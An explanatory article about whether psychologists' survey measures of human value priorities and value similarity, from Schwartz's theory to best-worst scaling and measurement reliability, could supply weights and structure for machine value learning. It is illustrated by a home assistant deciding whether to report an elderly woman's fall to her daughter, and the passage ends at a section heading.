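# Human value priorities and value similarity as data for machine value learning

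## What would it mean to give a machine weights and a structure for human values?

Value learning is the project of building a machine that infers what people value from data, instead of having programmers write the values in by hand. *Value Learning*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, traces the idea to a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey, in which an artificial agent is given a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes), each with a probability, and revises the probabilities as it interacts with the world. Much of the work since then has used people's choices as the data. Psychologists have spent decades collecting a different kind of data by asking people how important various values are to them and how similar they think those values are. These answers might give a learning machine weights for how much each value counts and a structure showing which values and situations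 are similar.

Suppose an 84-year-old woman lives alone in a flat with a home assistant, a program connected to a speaker and a few sensors. One evening she falls in the kitchen, gets up unhurt, and asks the assistant not to tell her daughter. A month earlier, the daughter had asked it to report anything like this. Telling the daughter would make a second, worse fall less likely to go unnoticed, but not telling her would leave the mother in charge of her own affairs.

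To choose well, the assistant must identify which values are at stake. Here they are security and self-direction (the psychologists' term for independent thought and action), and perhaps concern for a worried daughter. It must also estimate how far each action serves each value, including how much safer the woman would be and how much control she would lose. Finally, it needs weights for how much security and self-direction matter relative to each other. It can make mistakes at any of these steps. A machine that measures perfectly how much the woman values her independence will still choose badly if it scores a call to the daughter as a trivial intrusion.

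### The basic terms

Here, a value is a broad goal, such as security or equality, that guides a person's choices across many situations. A value priority is the importance a person gives one value relative to their other values. Someone can care a lot about security and still give it a low priority if they care more about their other values.

A trade-off weight measures how much of one value a decision-maker would give up for a set gain in another. "Independence matters more to me than safety" states a priority, while "I would accept a 2% higher yearly risk of lying hurt overnight to keep my daughter out of this" comes close to stating a weight. Inferring a weight from a priority requires an argument.

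The remaining definitions follow *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, a value is only a label until someone supplies a grounding, a rule that scores how far each action or outcome serves that value. A grounding and a person's trade-off weights together give that person's value system, which is their ranking of the actions or outcomes.

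Their running example is a choice between two car routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency (travel time) and −2.0 on sustainability (fuel use), and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If a driver gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway. This driver takes the highway, even though the city route scores better on efficiency. The driver would choose the city route only if the weight on efficiency exceeded about 2.7.

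Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units of measurement. Suppose someone converts the time costs from hours to minutes but leaves the weights at two to one. The city route now wins easily, though nothing about the driver has changed. This matters a great deal for survey data, because "twice as important" has no definite meaning until the scales are fixed, and a general questionnaire about values doesn't set a scale for kitchen falls or fuel.

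The literature often conflates the two quantities. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction, with weights that sum to one, and describes them as "the relative importance of each value". That phrase also fairly describes what psychologists measure, so it is tempting to use the survey numbers directly as weights.

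Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that everyone involved shares roughly the same grounding and differs only in how they weigh the values. They concede that this assumption can fail, because some people take fairness to mean balanced give and take, while others take it to mean an equal distribution of workload. Two such people could give identical answers to a questionnaire and still rank the same actions differently.

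### Preferences, attitudes and moral principles

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. They propose giving each word its own meaning. Values are the most general and abstract, people form goals when they apply their values in a particular context, and preferences are priorities between options. The woman's wish that the assistant keep quiet is a preference. It may come from self-direction or from a wish to spare her daughter worry, and the right response depends on which. The assistant might offer an alarm that only she controls if she is protecting her independence, or suggest that she mention the fall herself and say she is fine if she is protecting her daughter.

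Sotala (2016) argued in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that preferences are therefore a poor target for a learning machine. The standard concept treats a preference as a black box that turns a situation into a decision, with no record of the reasons, so a machine has no basis for revising the preference when the world changes. His example is American property law, which once gave landowners unlimited rights to the space above their land. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946, presumably because landowners lost little that they had cared about. A machine that had learned only the preference "ownership extends upwards indefinitely" could not have worked out that the law should change.

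An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing, such as fall alarms or nuclear power. Values influence attitudes, but other things do too. Sotala cites a survey of American adults in which people's general worldview and the feelings they associated with nuclear power each independently predicted their support for it.

A moral principle, such as "a competent adult decides who hears about her health", is a standard for what one may or must do, and it can apply whatever anyone's priorities are. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes rights as claims that resist aggregation, meaning that nobody may do certain things to a person, even for a larger total benefit. A weighted total has no natural place for such claims. Values in the psychologists' sense need not be moral, since their lists include power and pleasure. Gabriel adds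 that nobody can work out what ought to be done just by studying what people do or believe, because people can be mistaken. This applies to survey answers as much as to behaviour.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle the matter

Instead of asking people about their values, researchers can watch what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning methods take a record of choices and look for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function is a rule that scores each action in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes one such system, which Google Maps researchers fitted to 110 million trips. It estimated how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

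Rawat and Rust also list a foundational problem in both economics and machine learning: many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless because, for example, doubling every reward changes no choice. Observing the person in enough different environments can remove some of the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified an ambiguity that arises because people make mistakes, and further observation may not remove it.

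One model of a person has two parts, a reward function (what she wants) and a planner (everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and blunders). An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour, because a planner can output it regardless of the goal.

Suppose the woman has fallen three times and told nobody. She may rank independence above safety and act accordingly, or she may rank safety first but badly underestimate the chance of a serious fall. She could even, though the idea is absurd, want to come to harm and be completely inept at pursuing it. All three explanations can predict that she will stay silent after a fourth fall.

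One would expect a taste for simple explanations to rule out the absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it doesn't, taking the length of the shortest computer program as the measure of simplicity. Reverse all of a person's goals, then reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever it is given, and the behaviour is unchanged while the program grows by very little. Some empty explanations are about as short as any can be, such as "her only goal is to do exactly what she does". A realistic account has to specify which biases operate, when, and how strongly, and it is probably longer. (They argued for this last step informally and labelled it a conjecture.)

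They concluded that a learning system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. People can read one another's motives, so they presumably share such assumptions already.

Studies with more optimistic results start from assumptions of this kind. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports recovering the values behind choices in economic games "at fine resolution and with calibrated uncertainty", given a model of how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how wrong the standard models of choice can be before the inference fails, and notes that no simple model is likely to capture the true relation between what people want and what they do.

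Questionnaires have the same problem, because ticking a box is also behaviour. A respondent who marks security as "very important" may be reporting her goals, flattering herself or misreading the question. McKinlay and colleagues note that people struggle to express their values outside concrete examples. Using survey data therefore also requires a normative assumption, that people's considered reports of what matters to them are evidence about their goals. This assumption is fairly natural, and at least it is explicit.

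### Psychology as a starting point

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, pointed out that a machine that learns values by observation must begin with some rough assumptions about them. The better these assumptions are, the fewer examples the machine needs. If it acts while it learns, fewer examples should also mean fewer harmful mistakes. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, repeated the argument but called for researchers to identify the "linchpin" findings about human values and replicate those first, because large replication projects had found that many published results in psychology and other fields could not be reproduced.

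For example, suppose a machine is trying to learn whether the woman puts independence or safety first, and each refusal of help is twice as likely if she puts independence first. Starting from even odds, the machine needs five refusals to become 95% sure that she puts independence first. If survey data justify starting at four to one in favour of independence, it needs three. If the survey data are misleading about her and the machine starts at four to one in favour of safety, it needs seven.

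When the observations are informative, a bad starting point slows learning, but the evidence eventually corrects it. When both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's cases, the machine keeps the odds it started with, whatever it observes. Prior information is most valuable in these cases, but errors in it are also most dangerous, which is why the demand for replication is important.

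Both papers are proposals and contain no experiment. The psychology they draw on is mostly the neuroscience of emotion that humans share with other mammals, so applying their argument to value surveys is an extension. Sotala approached the same gap differently, complaining that nobody had given value learners a satisfactory definition of human values. He asked for one that fits the findings of psychology, allows for differences between individuals, and covers inner conflict and change. He proposed that values are concepts that have acquired a positive or negative feeling because they group together situations that were rewarding in the past. He conceded that this definition was not yet specific enough to yield new predictions.

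### Schwartz's theory of basic values

The most relevant psychological theory is Shalom Schwartz's, published in 1992. It distinguishes ten basic values by their underlying goals and sorts them into four higher-order groups.

| Higher-order group | Value | Central goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
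| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
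| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the list more finely, into nineteen values. They split security, for example, into personal and societal security, and only the first is at issue in the woman's kitchen.

The theory also arranges the values in a circle, which researchers recover statistically from people's answers. Neighbouring values share a motive. For example, power and achievement both involve social esteem, and conformity and security both protect order. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as openness to change does with conservation and self-enhancement does with self-transcendence. Schwartz regards the boundaries between values as somewhat arbitrary, since each motive blends into the next.

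The theory places security and self-direction on opposing sides, so it correctly classifies the woman's case as a typical conflict. But it describes motives in general, and particular actions can be exceptions. An alarm that only she controls serves both values, and a machine would need a good grounding to detect that.

### Two kinds of data and two jobs

Data on priorities describe which values people put first. They may show that a particular woman puts self-direction above security, or that people in her country tend to. These data might supply trade-off weights, or at least a sensible first guess at them.

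Data on how similar values, actions or whole cases are could help a machine generalise. Sotala observes that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) works well only if the learner can tell which situations to treat as alike. He cites DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which represented some Space Invaders screens as similar because they were about equally promising, even though they looked different. The home assistant also has to tell which situations to treat as alike. A week of missed tablets makes no sound, but it raises the same question about the daughter as a fall does. A dropped vase doesn't raise that question, though it may sound much like a fall.

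The value circle similarly lets a machine use one of a person's values to estimate others. If someone cares greatly about security, the machine can guess that conformity also ranks fairly high for them and stimulation fairly low, before asking about either.

Neither kind of data can replace the other. The woman and her daughter might agree completely that reporting the fall is nearly the same act as reporting the missed tablets, even if one would forbid both reports and the other insist on them.

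## How do surveys turn answers into value priorities?

An importance score is a survey's measure of a value priority, and its meaning depends on the task used to produce it. Researchers have asked people to rank values, rate them one at a time, compare themselves with imaginary strangers, and choose between values in pairs or small sets. If the 84-year-old woman did all of these tasks, her home assistant would have a set of scores from each, and a one-point gap between self-direction and security would mean something different in each set.

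### Ranking

Most early research on values used rankings. In the Value Survey, which the social psychologist Milton Rokeach introduced in 1967, respondents order two lists of 18 values by how important each value is to them. One list contains goals, such as freedom, equality and family security. The other contains ways of behaving, such as honesty, obedience and independence. Each value's score is its rank in its list, from 1 for the most important to 18 for the least.

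A ranking prevents people from calling every value equally important, but it doesn't show how much more they value one than another. A woman who would give up almost anything for her freedom and a woman who slightly prefers freedom to equality can produce the same ranking. Because Rokeach kept the two lists separate, neither woman compares family security with independence, which is close to the choice in the kitchen.

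According to *Review of Best-Worst Scaling Method*, people struggle to rank more than seven items, and their answers to long lists tend to change when they repeat the task. Schwartz, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, objected that Rokeach's lists omit tradition and power and are too abstract for people with little schooling.

### Rating

In Schwartz's own questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate how important each of 57 values is as a guiding principle in their lives. Each item names a value and explains it briefly, as in "creativity (uniqueness, imagination)". The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important), 3 (important) and 6 (very important) to 7 (of supreme importance). According to *Using Personal Values to Understand the Motivational Basis of Amity Goal Orientation*, the scale is lopsided because it follows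 the distinctions people naturally make when they think about values.

Respondents first rate the item that matters most to them, then the one they most oppose or, if they oppose none, the least important one. This fixes both ends of the scale before they rate the other 55. The score for each value is the mean rating of its items. If a respondent rates the five self-direction items (creativity, freedom, independence, curiosity and choosing their own goals) 5, 7, 7, 4 and 7, their self-direction score is 6.0.

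Schwartz and his colleagues later designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire for people who find such abstract words difficult. Respondents read short descriptions of people and answer "How much like you is this person?" One portrait begins "It is important to her to live in secure surroundings" and adds that she avoids danger. The six answers run from "not like me at all" (scored 1) to "very much like me" (6). The designers simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

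The survey's designers also deliberately had respondents ask "how like me is she?" so that they would attend to what the portrait describes. Respondents who instead asked "how like her am I?" might think of dozens of their own characteristics, fail to find them in the portrait, and overlook that the values match.

Schwartz proposed a 21-item version for the European Social Survey, which covers large samples across the continent. This version takes five or six minutes and has three items for universalism but only two for each of the other values. One security item is the portrait about secure surroundings, and the other concerns threats to the country and to social order. If the woman answers 6 to the first and 2 to the second, she gets a middling 4.0 for security, which doesn't show how much she cares about her own safety.

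*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) gives evidence that combining different values in one score matters. It cites a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who cared about societal security tended to think that immigration had bad consequences, while caring about personal security made no difference. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* describes the revised portrait questionnaire, which uses 57 statements to score the nineteen values separately.

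Schwartz gave both the original survey and the portraits to Israeli students. The two scores for the same value correlated at between 0.44 (conformity) and 0.70 (stimulation), where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The group's average scores for the ten values correlated at 0.95. So the choice of questionnaire hardly affected the group's value priorities, but it did affect an individual's, partly because of random error. Some neighbouring values were also hard to tell apart. Students' hedonism scores on the original survey correlated at 0.50 with their hedonism scores on the portraits and at 0.49 with their stimulation scores on the portraits.

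### Why ratings bunch together

Ratings of values tend to cluster near the top of the scale. People generally regard values as desirable, and a respondent who marks security as "very important" can mark self-direction the same way. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) treats this clustering as a problem with rating any set of popular things. Some respondents who give every item the same high rating are careless, but others may be answering accurately.

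In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz’s Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere gave the Schwartz Value Survey to 202 members of an online panel in Western Australia. Eight of the ten average scores were above the midpoint of the scale, and four values (universalism, security, self-direction and conformity) tied at 4.36. The average ratings therefore don't show how this group would rank the two values at stake in the woman's kitchen.

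People use rating scales differently. Schwartz found that some respondents rate most values as highly important, some stay near the middle of the scale, and others give high ratings to only a few values. Two people who care equally about a value may choose different labels, such as "important" and "very important", and some people agree with almost anything. Translators also face the problem of finding equivalent words for each label.

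### Centring

The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. Suppose one person rates four values 6, 5, 5 and 4, and another rates the same values 4, 3, 3 and 2. Their averages are 5 and 3, so after centring both have scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1.

Schwartz argues that researchers should measure the relative importance of values because people act on trade-offs between them. For example, an employee whose boss makes an unreasonable request can serve conformity and security by complying or self-direction by refusing. Rating all three values two points higher than a colleague does would not change her choice. When researchers study how values relate to something else, Schwartz prefers to leave the ratings as they are and include each person's average rating as a separate variable in the analysis, which serves much the same purpose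 as adjusting the ratings.

Centring removes differences in how people use the rating scale, but it may also remove a real difference, because the person with the higher ratings may care more about all four values. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, called this possibility "value-guidedness" and tested it on survey answers from 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. People with higher average ratings were somewhat more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22) and to feel positive about themselves (0.24). Average ratings were more weakly correlated with how often people met friends (0.09) or attended religious services (0.07).

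Borg and Bardi read this as evidence that the average is meaningful. But people's habits in using the response scale could produce the same pattern, because someone who tends to agree with statements about values will probably also agree with "I am always optimistic about my future". Such habits should matter less for questions about how often people do something, and the correlations for those questions were smaller. Borg and Bardi left open whether researchers should centre scores, and concluded only that it is premature to discard the average routinely.

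Centring also makes each person's scores depend on one another, because they must sum to zero. If the first person changes the rating of 4 to a 6, the average rises to 5.5, and the two values still rated 5 drop from 0 to −0.5. This dependence pushes correlations downwards. When ten scores vary equally and always sum to zero, the average correlation between them is −0.11, whatever people value. In Borg and Bardi's data, the correlation between tradition and good health went from −0.10 with raw ratings to −0.22 with centred ones. The second figure means that people who rate tradition highly compared with their other values tend to report worse health, while the first is about people who give tradition a high rating, whatever their other ratings.

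The negative numbers are easy to misread. The first person's −1 for the last value came from a rating of 4, which is above "important" on the Schwartz Value Survey. A program that used −1 directly as a trade-off weight would treat every gain in that value as a loss.

Centring does not remove differences in spread. Ratings of 7, 5, 5 and 3 become 2, 0, 0 and −2, twice the spread of the earlier example. Someone who gives these ratings may have stronger priorities or may just prefer the ends of the scale. Schwartz assumes such differences are real, and he avoids rescaling everyone to the same spread because that would magnify the effect of errors in individual answers.

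### Paired comparisons

Researchers can have people compare values directly instead of correcting their ratings afterwards. Ten values make 45 pairs, and nineteen make 171. *Online Assessment of Value Preferences by Paired Comparisons* (2008) describes a task in which each screen shows two of Schwartz's ten values, and respondents indicate how much more important one is than the other. In a simpler form of the task, they only pick the more important value.

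The standard way to turn simple picks into a scale is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a positive number, its worth, written *u*. The probability that people choose item *a* over item *b* is

*p*(*a* over *b*) = *u*(*a*) / (*u*(*a*) + *u*(*b*))

Suppose 75 out of 100 people choose self-direction over security. The odds are three to one, so if security has a worth of 1, self-direction has a worth of 3. If the same people choose security over stimulation by two to one, stimulation has a worth of 0.5. The model then predicts that they will choose self-direction over stimulation by six to one, or about 86% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no set of worths fits all three results exactly.

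With ten values, the model fits 45 proportions, one for each pair, using nine free numbers, since the tenth only sets the unit. A computer searches for the worths that make the observed choices most likely, then checks how well they fit. *The Bradley–Terry Regression Trunk approach for Modeling Preference Data with Small Trees* sets out an equivalent form, obtained by taking logarithms, in which the logarithm of the odds equals the difference between two scores. The same choices can therefore yield either ratios between worths or differences between scores.

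Kattner and Gast (2022), in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, tested the model on paintings and faces. In the first experiment, participants rated 20 abstract paintings and then chose between all 190 pairs. The model fitted the choices of the 144 participants analysed, and the best-liked painting had a worth 16.58 times that of the least-liked one. The ratings followed the logarithm of the worths, so each equal step up the rating scale corresponded to multiplying the worth by the same factor. A rating of 8 therefore did not mean twice the liking of a rating of 4.

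The simple model assumes that a choice between two items doesn't depend on what they share with each other or with the rest of the set. It didn't fit the faces until Kattner and Gast allowed for gender as a separate consideration. Values might violate the assumption in a similar way, since neighbours on the value circle share a motive.

Of the 144 participants, 137 chose the best-liked painting over the least-liked one, but every one of the 137 might have preferred it only slightly. The figure of 16.58 therefore doesn't show that anyone liked the first painting sixteen times as much. The same problem arises when one person answers many times. If the woman chooses self-direction in every comparison, its estimated worth grows without limit, because perfect consistency corresponds to infinite strength in the model.

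Paired comparisons seem to measure what centred ratings are meant to capture. Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues (2015) noted in *On the relative importance of personal values* that nobody had checked whether centred ratings match explicit comparisons. They gave people in Germany, Brazil, Spain and Israel both a computerised comparison task and the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and Schwartz's structure of values appeared with either method. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* reports a survey experiment in which comparisons took longer than ratings but gave more reliable and more valid scores. The items concerned liberal democracy, so the result may not carry over fully to basic values.

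### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, respondents see a small set of values and mark the most and least important, which gives many comparisons with fewer screens. One set in Lee, Soutar and Louviere's version includes "helpful, honest, forgiving" for benevolence, "successful, capable, ambitious" for achievement and "clean, national security, social order" for security.

When a respondent marks the most and least important values in a set of five, those two clicks settle seven of the ten possible pairs. The most important value ranks above the other four, and the three unmarked values rank above the least important one. The newer Best-Worst Refined Values scale has 21 sets of five, in which each value appears five times and appears with every other value once. A respondent who completes it settles 147 of 210 pairs with 42 clicks.

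The simplest way to score a value is to subtract the number of times a person marked it least important from the number of times they marked it most important, then divide by the number of times it appeared. For example, if self-direction appears five times and a person marks it most important three times and least important once, it scores (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. Scores range from −1 to +1.

Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, instead scored the same kind of answers by taking the square root of the ratio of "most" to "least" choices, because this produces finer gradations. Their scores run from 0.25 to 4.00. The choice of formula can change the spacing between values even when the answers are identical. If someone marks one value as most important all five times, never marks a second value, and marks a third as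 least important all five times, the counting method gives 1, 0 and −1, which places the second value halfway between the others. The ratio method gives 4, 1 and 0.25, which places the second value much closer to the third.

The design also sets the ceiling of 4.00, because no value appears more than five times. In Lake and colleagues' sample of 2,875 Australian adults, 92% marked at least one value as most important on four or five of its five appearances. Many people therefore score at or near the ceiling on their top value, and the scale can't distinguish an overwhelming priority from a mild but steady one.

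### How the formats compare

Lee, Soutar and Louviere randomly assigned members of their panel to the Schwartz Value Survey (the 202 people described earlier) or to the best-worst task (404 people). Both groups put benevolence first on average, and stimulation, tradition and power last. The best-worst scores separated the values that had tied in the ratings, though not always by much. Self-direction averaged 0.18, universalism and conformity 0.13, and security 0.06. The questionnaire with the best-worst task took 12 minutes less on average.

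Lee and colleagues saw it as an advantage of the best-worst method that its averages, unlike those of the ratings, spread evenly around the midpoint of the scale. The scoring guarantees part of this, because every "most" comes with a "least" and a person's scores must balance out around zero. Best-worst scores therefore depend on one another, just as centred ratings do. They also wrote that the method avoids the loss of information that centring causes, but the method never collects that information, because respondents cannot indicate that all the values matter greatly to them, or that none does.

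They also asked people how often they did twenty behaviours, two for each value. With raw ratings, they found 55 statistically significant links between a value and a behaviour that expressed neither that value nor its neighbours. Adjusting for each person's average rating reduced this to seven. The best-worst scores produced eight, though that group was twice as large, which makes such links easier to detect. Most of the improvement seems to come from using relative scores, which researchers can also get from ordinary ratings. The journal version of the method, published in 2008, again recovered Schwartz's value structure in a series of samples and took less time than the ratings.

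In *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*, Lee, Sneddon and colleagues (2019) introduced the Best-Worst Refined Values scale because all the evidence for the nineteen values had come from the revised portrait questionnaire and might have been a product of its wording. Their three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 people, all supported the nineteen values and a new one, animal welfare. In the third study, they compared the scale with the revised portraits and with reported behaviour. The two methods agreed on each value while keeping the nineteen distinct, and people gave similar answers when they took the test again.

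These results make it unlikely that the list of values is a by-product of one way of asking, but they don't show what the distances between scores mean.

### Orders, differences and ratios

Some scores show only order, so a 6 is higher than a 5 but we can't tell by how much. Others also show the size of differences. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because ratios require a meaningful zero. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) points out that no comparative method can locate zero from comparisons alone, so these methods can't show whether a person's top value matters enormously or only a little.

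The ratios from a Bradley–Terry model are the odds that people choose one value over another. They don't measure how much of one value people would give up to gain some of another, because nobody doing these tasks trades stated amounts.

| Format | Score | What the scores support |
|---|---|---|
| Rokeach's ranking | Position from 1 to 18 | An order within each list |
| Schwartz Value Survey | Mean of ratings from −1 to 7, usually centred | An order, and differences if the steps on the scale are equal |
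| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Mean of answers from 1 to 6, usually centred | An order, and differences if the steps between answers are equal |
| Graded paired comparisons | Average margin over the other values | Differences, if people use the grades evenly |
| Simple paired comparisons | Bradley–Terry worth | Ratios of choice odds, if the model fits |
| Best-worst scaling, counts | "Most" minus "least", divided by appearances | An order, and approximate differences |
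| Best-worst scaling, ratios | Square root of "most" over "least" | Ratios of how often a person makes each choice, with a ceiling set by the number of appearances |

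## How accurate is a person's measured value profile?

A person's value profile is their set of importance scores for all the values a survey measures. Suppose the home assistant has the 84-year-old woman's profile from a single questionnaire. Her scores could differ from her real priorities because of random error, systematic error or invalidity.

Random error raises a score on one occasion and lowers it on another. The woman might hesitate between "like me" and "very much like me" for a portrait about security, and tick one today and the other next week. Systematic error shifts a score the same way every time. If her daughter always sits beside her while she answers, she may consistently overstate how much she cares about security. Habits in using the response scale also cause systematic error, and centring corrects for only some of these habits. A score is invalid to the extent that it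 measures something other than the value it is named after. For example, the power score in the Portrait Values Questionnaire includes an answer about wanting to be rich, but some people want money mainly as a sign of success, which belongs under achievement.

If the woman filled in the questionnaire ten times and the assistant averaged the results, most of the random error would cancel out, but the systematic error and the invalidity would remain.

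### How often random error reverses two values

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. The standard error of measurement converts it into points on the scale:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation describes how widely people's scores spread around the average. If it is 1 and the reliability is 0.70, the standard error is √0.30, or about 0.55. The woman's score on one occasion will typically differ by about half a point from the average she would get over many repetitions, which psychologists call her true score.

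The assistant needs the gap between two scores, and both contain error. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.30 + 0.30), or about 0.77. Suppose the woman's true score for self-direction is 0.5 higher than her true score for security. Her measured scores will be in the opposite order whenever the error in the gap is below −0.5, which is 0.65 standard errors below zero. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens about 26% of the time.

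The same calculation gives the chance of a reversal for other gaps and reliabilities, again with a standard deviation of 1:

| Reliability of both scores | True gap of 0.25 | True gap of 0.5 | True gap of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 39% | 29% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 37% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.87 | 31% | 16% | 2% |

These reliabilities are realistic. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* reports reliabilities from 0.60 to 0.74 for a German version of the 21-item portrait questionnaire. For the 57-item version, *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports reliabilities from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for concern for nature. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch found that this version measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

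A machine that ranks all of a person's values from one questionnaire will therefore get some of the order wrong. If someone's ten true scores were spaced evenly, half a point apart, they would span 4.5 of the 5 points between the lowest and highest answers on the portrait questionnaire. Even then, at a reliability of 0.70, two or three of the nine neighbouring pairs would come out in the wrong order on average. Real scores are closer together, so real rankings probably contain more errors.

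The machine would do better to keep the uncertainty. If it has no other information, a measured gap of 0.5 in favour of self-direction gives odds of roughly three to one that the woman really puts self-direction first. The machine can update these odds as it learns more about her. It can also ask twice as many equally good questions about each value, which would cut the standard error of the gap from 0.77 to 0.55 and the chance of a reversal from 26% to 18%. Since the assistant's decision depends mostly on self-direction and security, it should ask its extra questions about those two.

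How often reversals occur also depends on whether the errors are independent. If the woman is in an agreeable mood and ticks higher answers throughout, the errors partly cancel when the assistant subtracts one score from the other, and reversals become rarer. Best-worst scores must add up to a fixed total, so an error that raises one score tends to lower another, which makes reversals more common.

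### Broad values and short scales

Researchers usually estimate reliability from a single sitting by checking how closely a person's answers to the items for one value agree. This method counts every disagreement between items as error, even when the items ask about different things. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* gives this as a reason not to expect high figures from scales with two or three items for each broad value. A researcher could easily raise the figure for universalism by asking about nature three times in slightly different words, but the resulting score would not measure how much the person values justice or peace.

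Schwartz chose his items to cover as much of each value as possible. Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, argued that this made some scores hard to interpret. They analysed answers to the 40-item portrait questionnaire from two groups of German students (395 and 321 people). The ten-value model did not fit the data in a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether answers correlate as they would if each set of items reflected a single underlying value.

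One problem was the item about being rich, which is meant to measure power. Its average correlation with the achievement items was 0.37 in one group and 0.44 in the other, but only 0.25 with the other two power items, which are about leading and giving orders. Once Knoppen and Saris let the item count towards achievement, its link to power almost disappeared.

The measures of both values at stake in the woman's kitchen had similar problems. The portrait about living in secure surroundings fitted better with conformity than with security. The self-direction items split into two pairs, one about making one's own decisions and the other about creativity and curiosity. The factors underlying these pairs correlated at only 0.41 and 0.53 in the two groups. Only the pair about making decisions bears on the fall, so a combined self-direction score could hide how much the woman minds the call to her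 daughter. A single security score can likewise hide how much she cares about her own safety.

Knoppen and Saris proposed replacing the ten values with fifteen narrower ones and dropping seven items. To show the benefit, they tested how strongly a broad universalism score and a narrow score for preserving nature each correlated with answers to ten questions about environmentally friendly behaviour and intentions. The narrow score had the stronger correlation on all ten questions, though the differences were modest. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.25 for donating to an environmental organisation, and from 0.31 to 0.37 for buying fruit and vegetables grown without chemicals.

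Narrower scores contain more random error because they average fewer answers. Most of the fifteen values keep only two items, and tradition keeps one. Knoppen and Saris also adjusted their model step by step to fit the students' answers, so some of the regrouping may be peculiar to students, although most of the changes were needed in both groups. The later 57-item questionnaire reduces the error in narrow scores by using three items per value, but it takes longer to fill in. A broad score may be good enough for a first guess about a stranger, but the assistant would need the narrow scores for the decision in the kitchen.

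### Social desirability

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, is hard to separate from values because most people regard values as desirable. *Value priorities and social desirability* distinguishes two reasons why people who score high on tests of this tendency might also rate certain values highly. They may be distorting their answers, either by rating everything higher or by copying the priorities of people around them. Or they may really care about getting on with others, in which case they should give higher ratings to values that promote social harmony, such as conformity and benevolence. The paper, subtitled "Much substance, some style", concludes that most of the link reflects what people really value.

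If that is right, statistically removing social desirability from the scores would also remove some of what people truly value. But the remaining distortion could matter, because it probably doesn't affect all values equally. According to *A Conceptual Framework for Understanding Variability in Student Perceptions*, the desire to appear conventional is more strongly associated with conservation and self-transcendence values than with openness to change and self-enhancement. In the woman's case, the distortion would tend to favour security over self-direction.

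Suppose her true gap is again 0.5 in favour of self-direction, but her daughter's presence adds 0.5 to every security answer. Each score is then equally likely to be the higher one, however many questions the assistant asks.

Indirect tests are meant to avoid the problem by inferring values from how quickly people sort words into categories. Danioni, Coen and colleagues gave 73 people an indirect test and the portrait questionnaire, and the two produced different priorities. Social desirability was related to the questionnaire answers. These results do not show that the indirect test was right, because reaction times have their own measurement problems and 73 people is a small sample.

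### Stability over time

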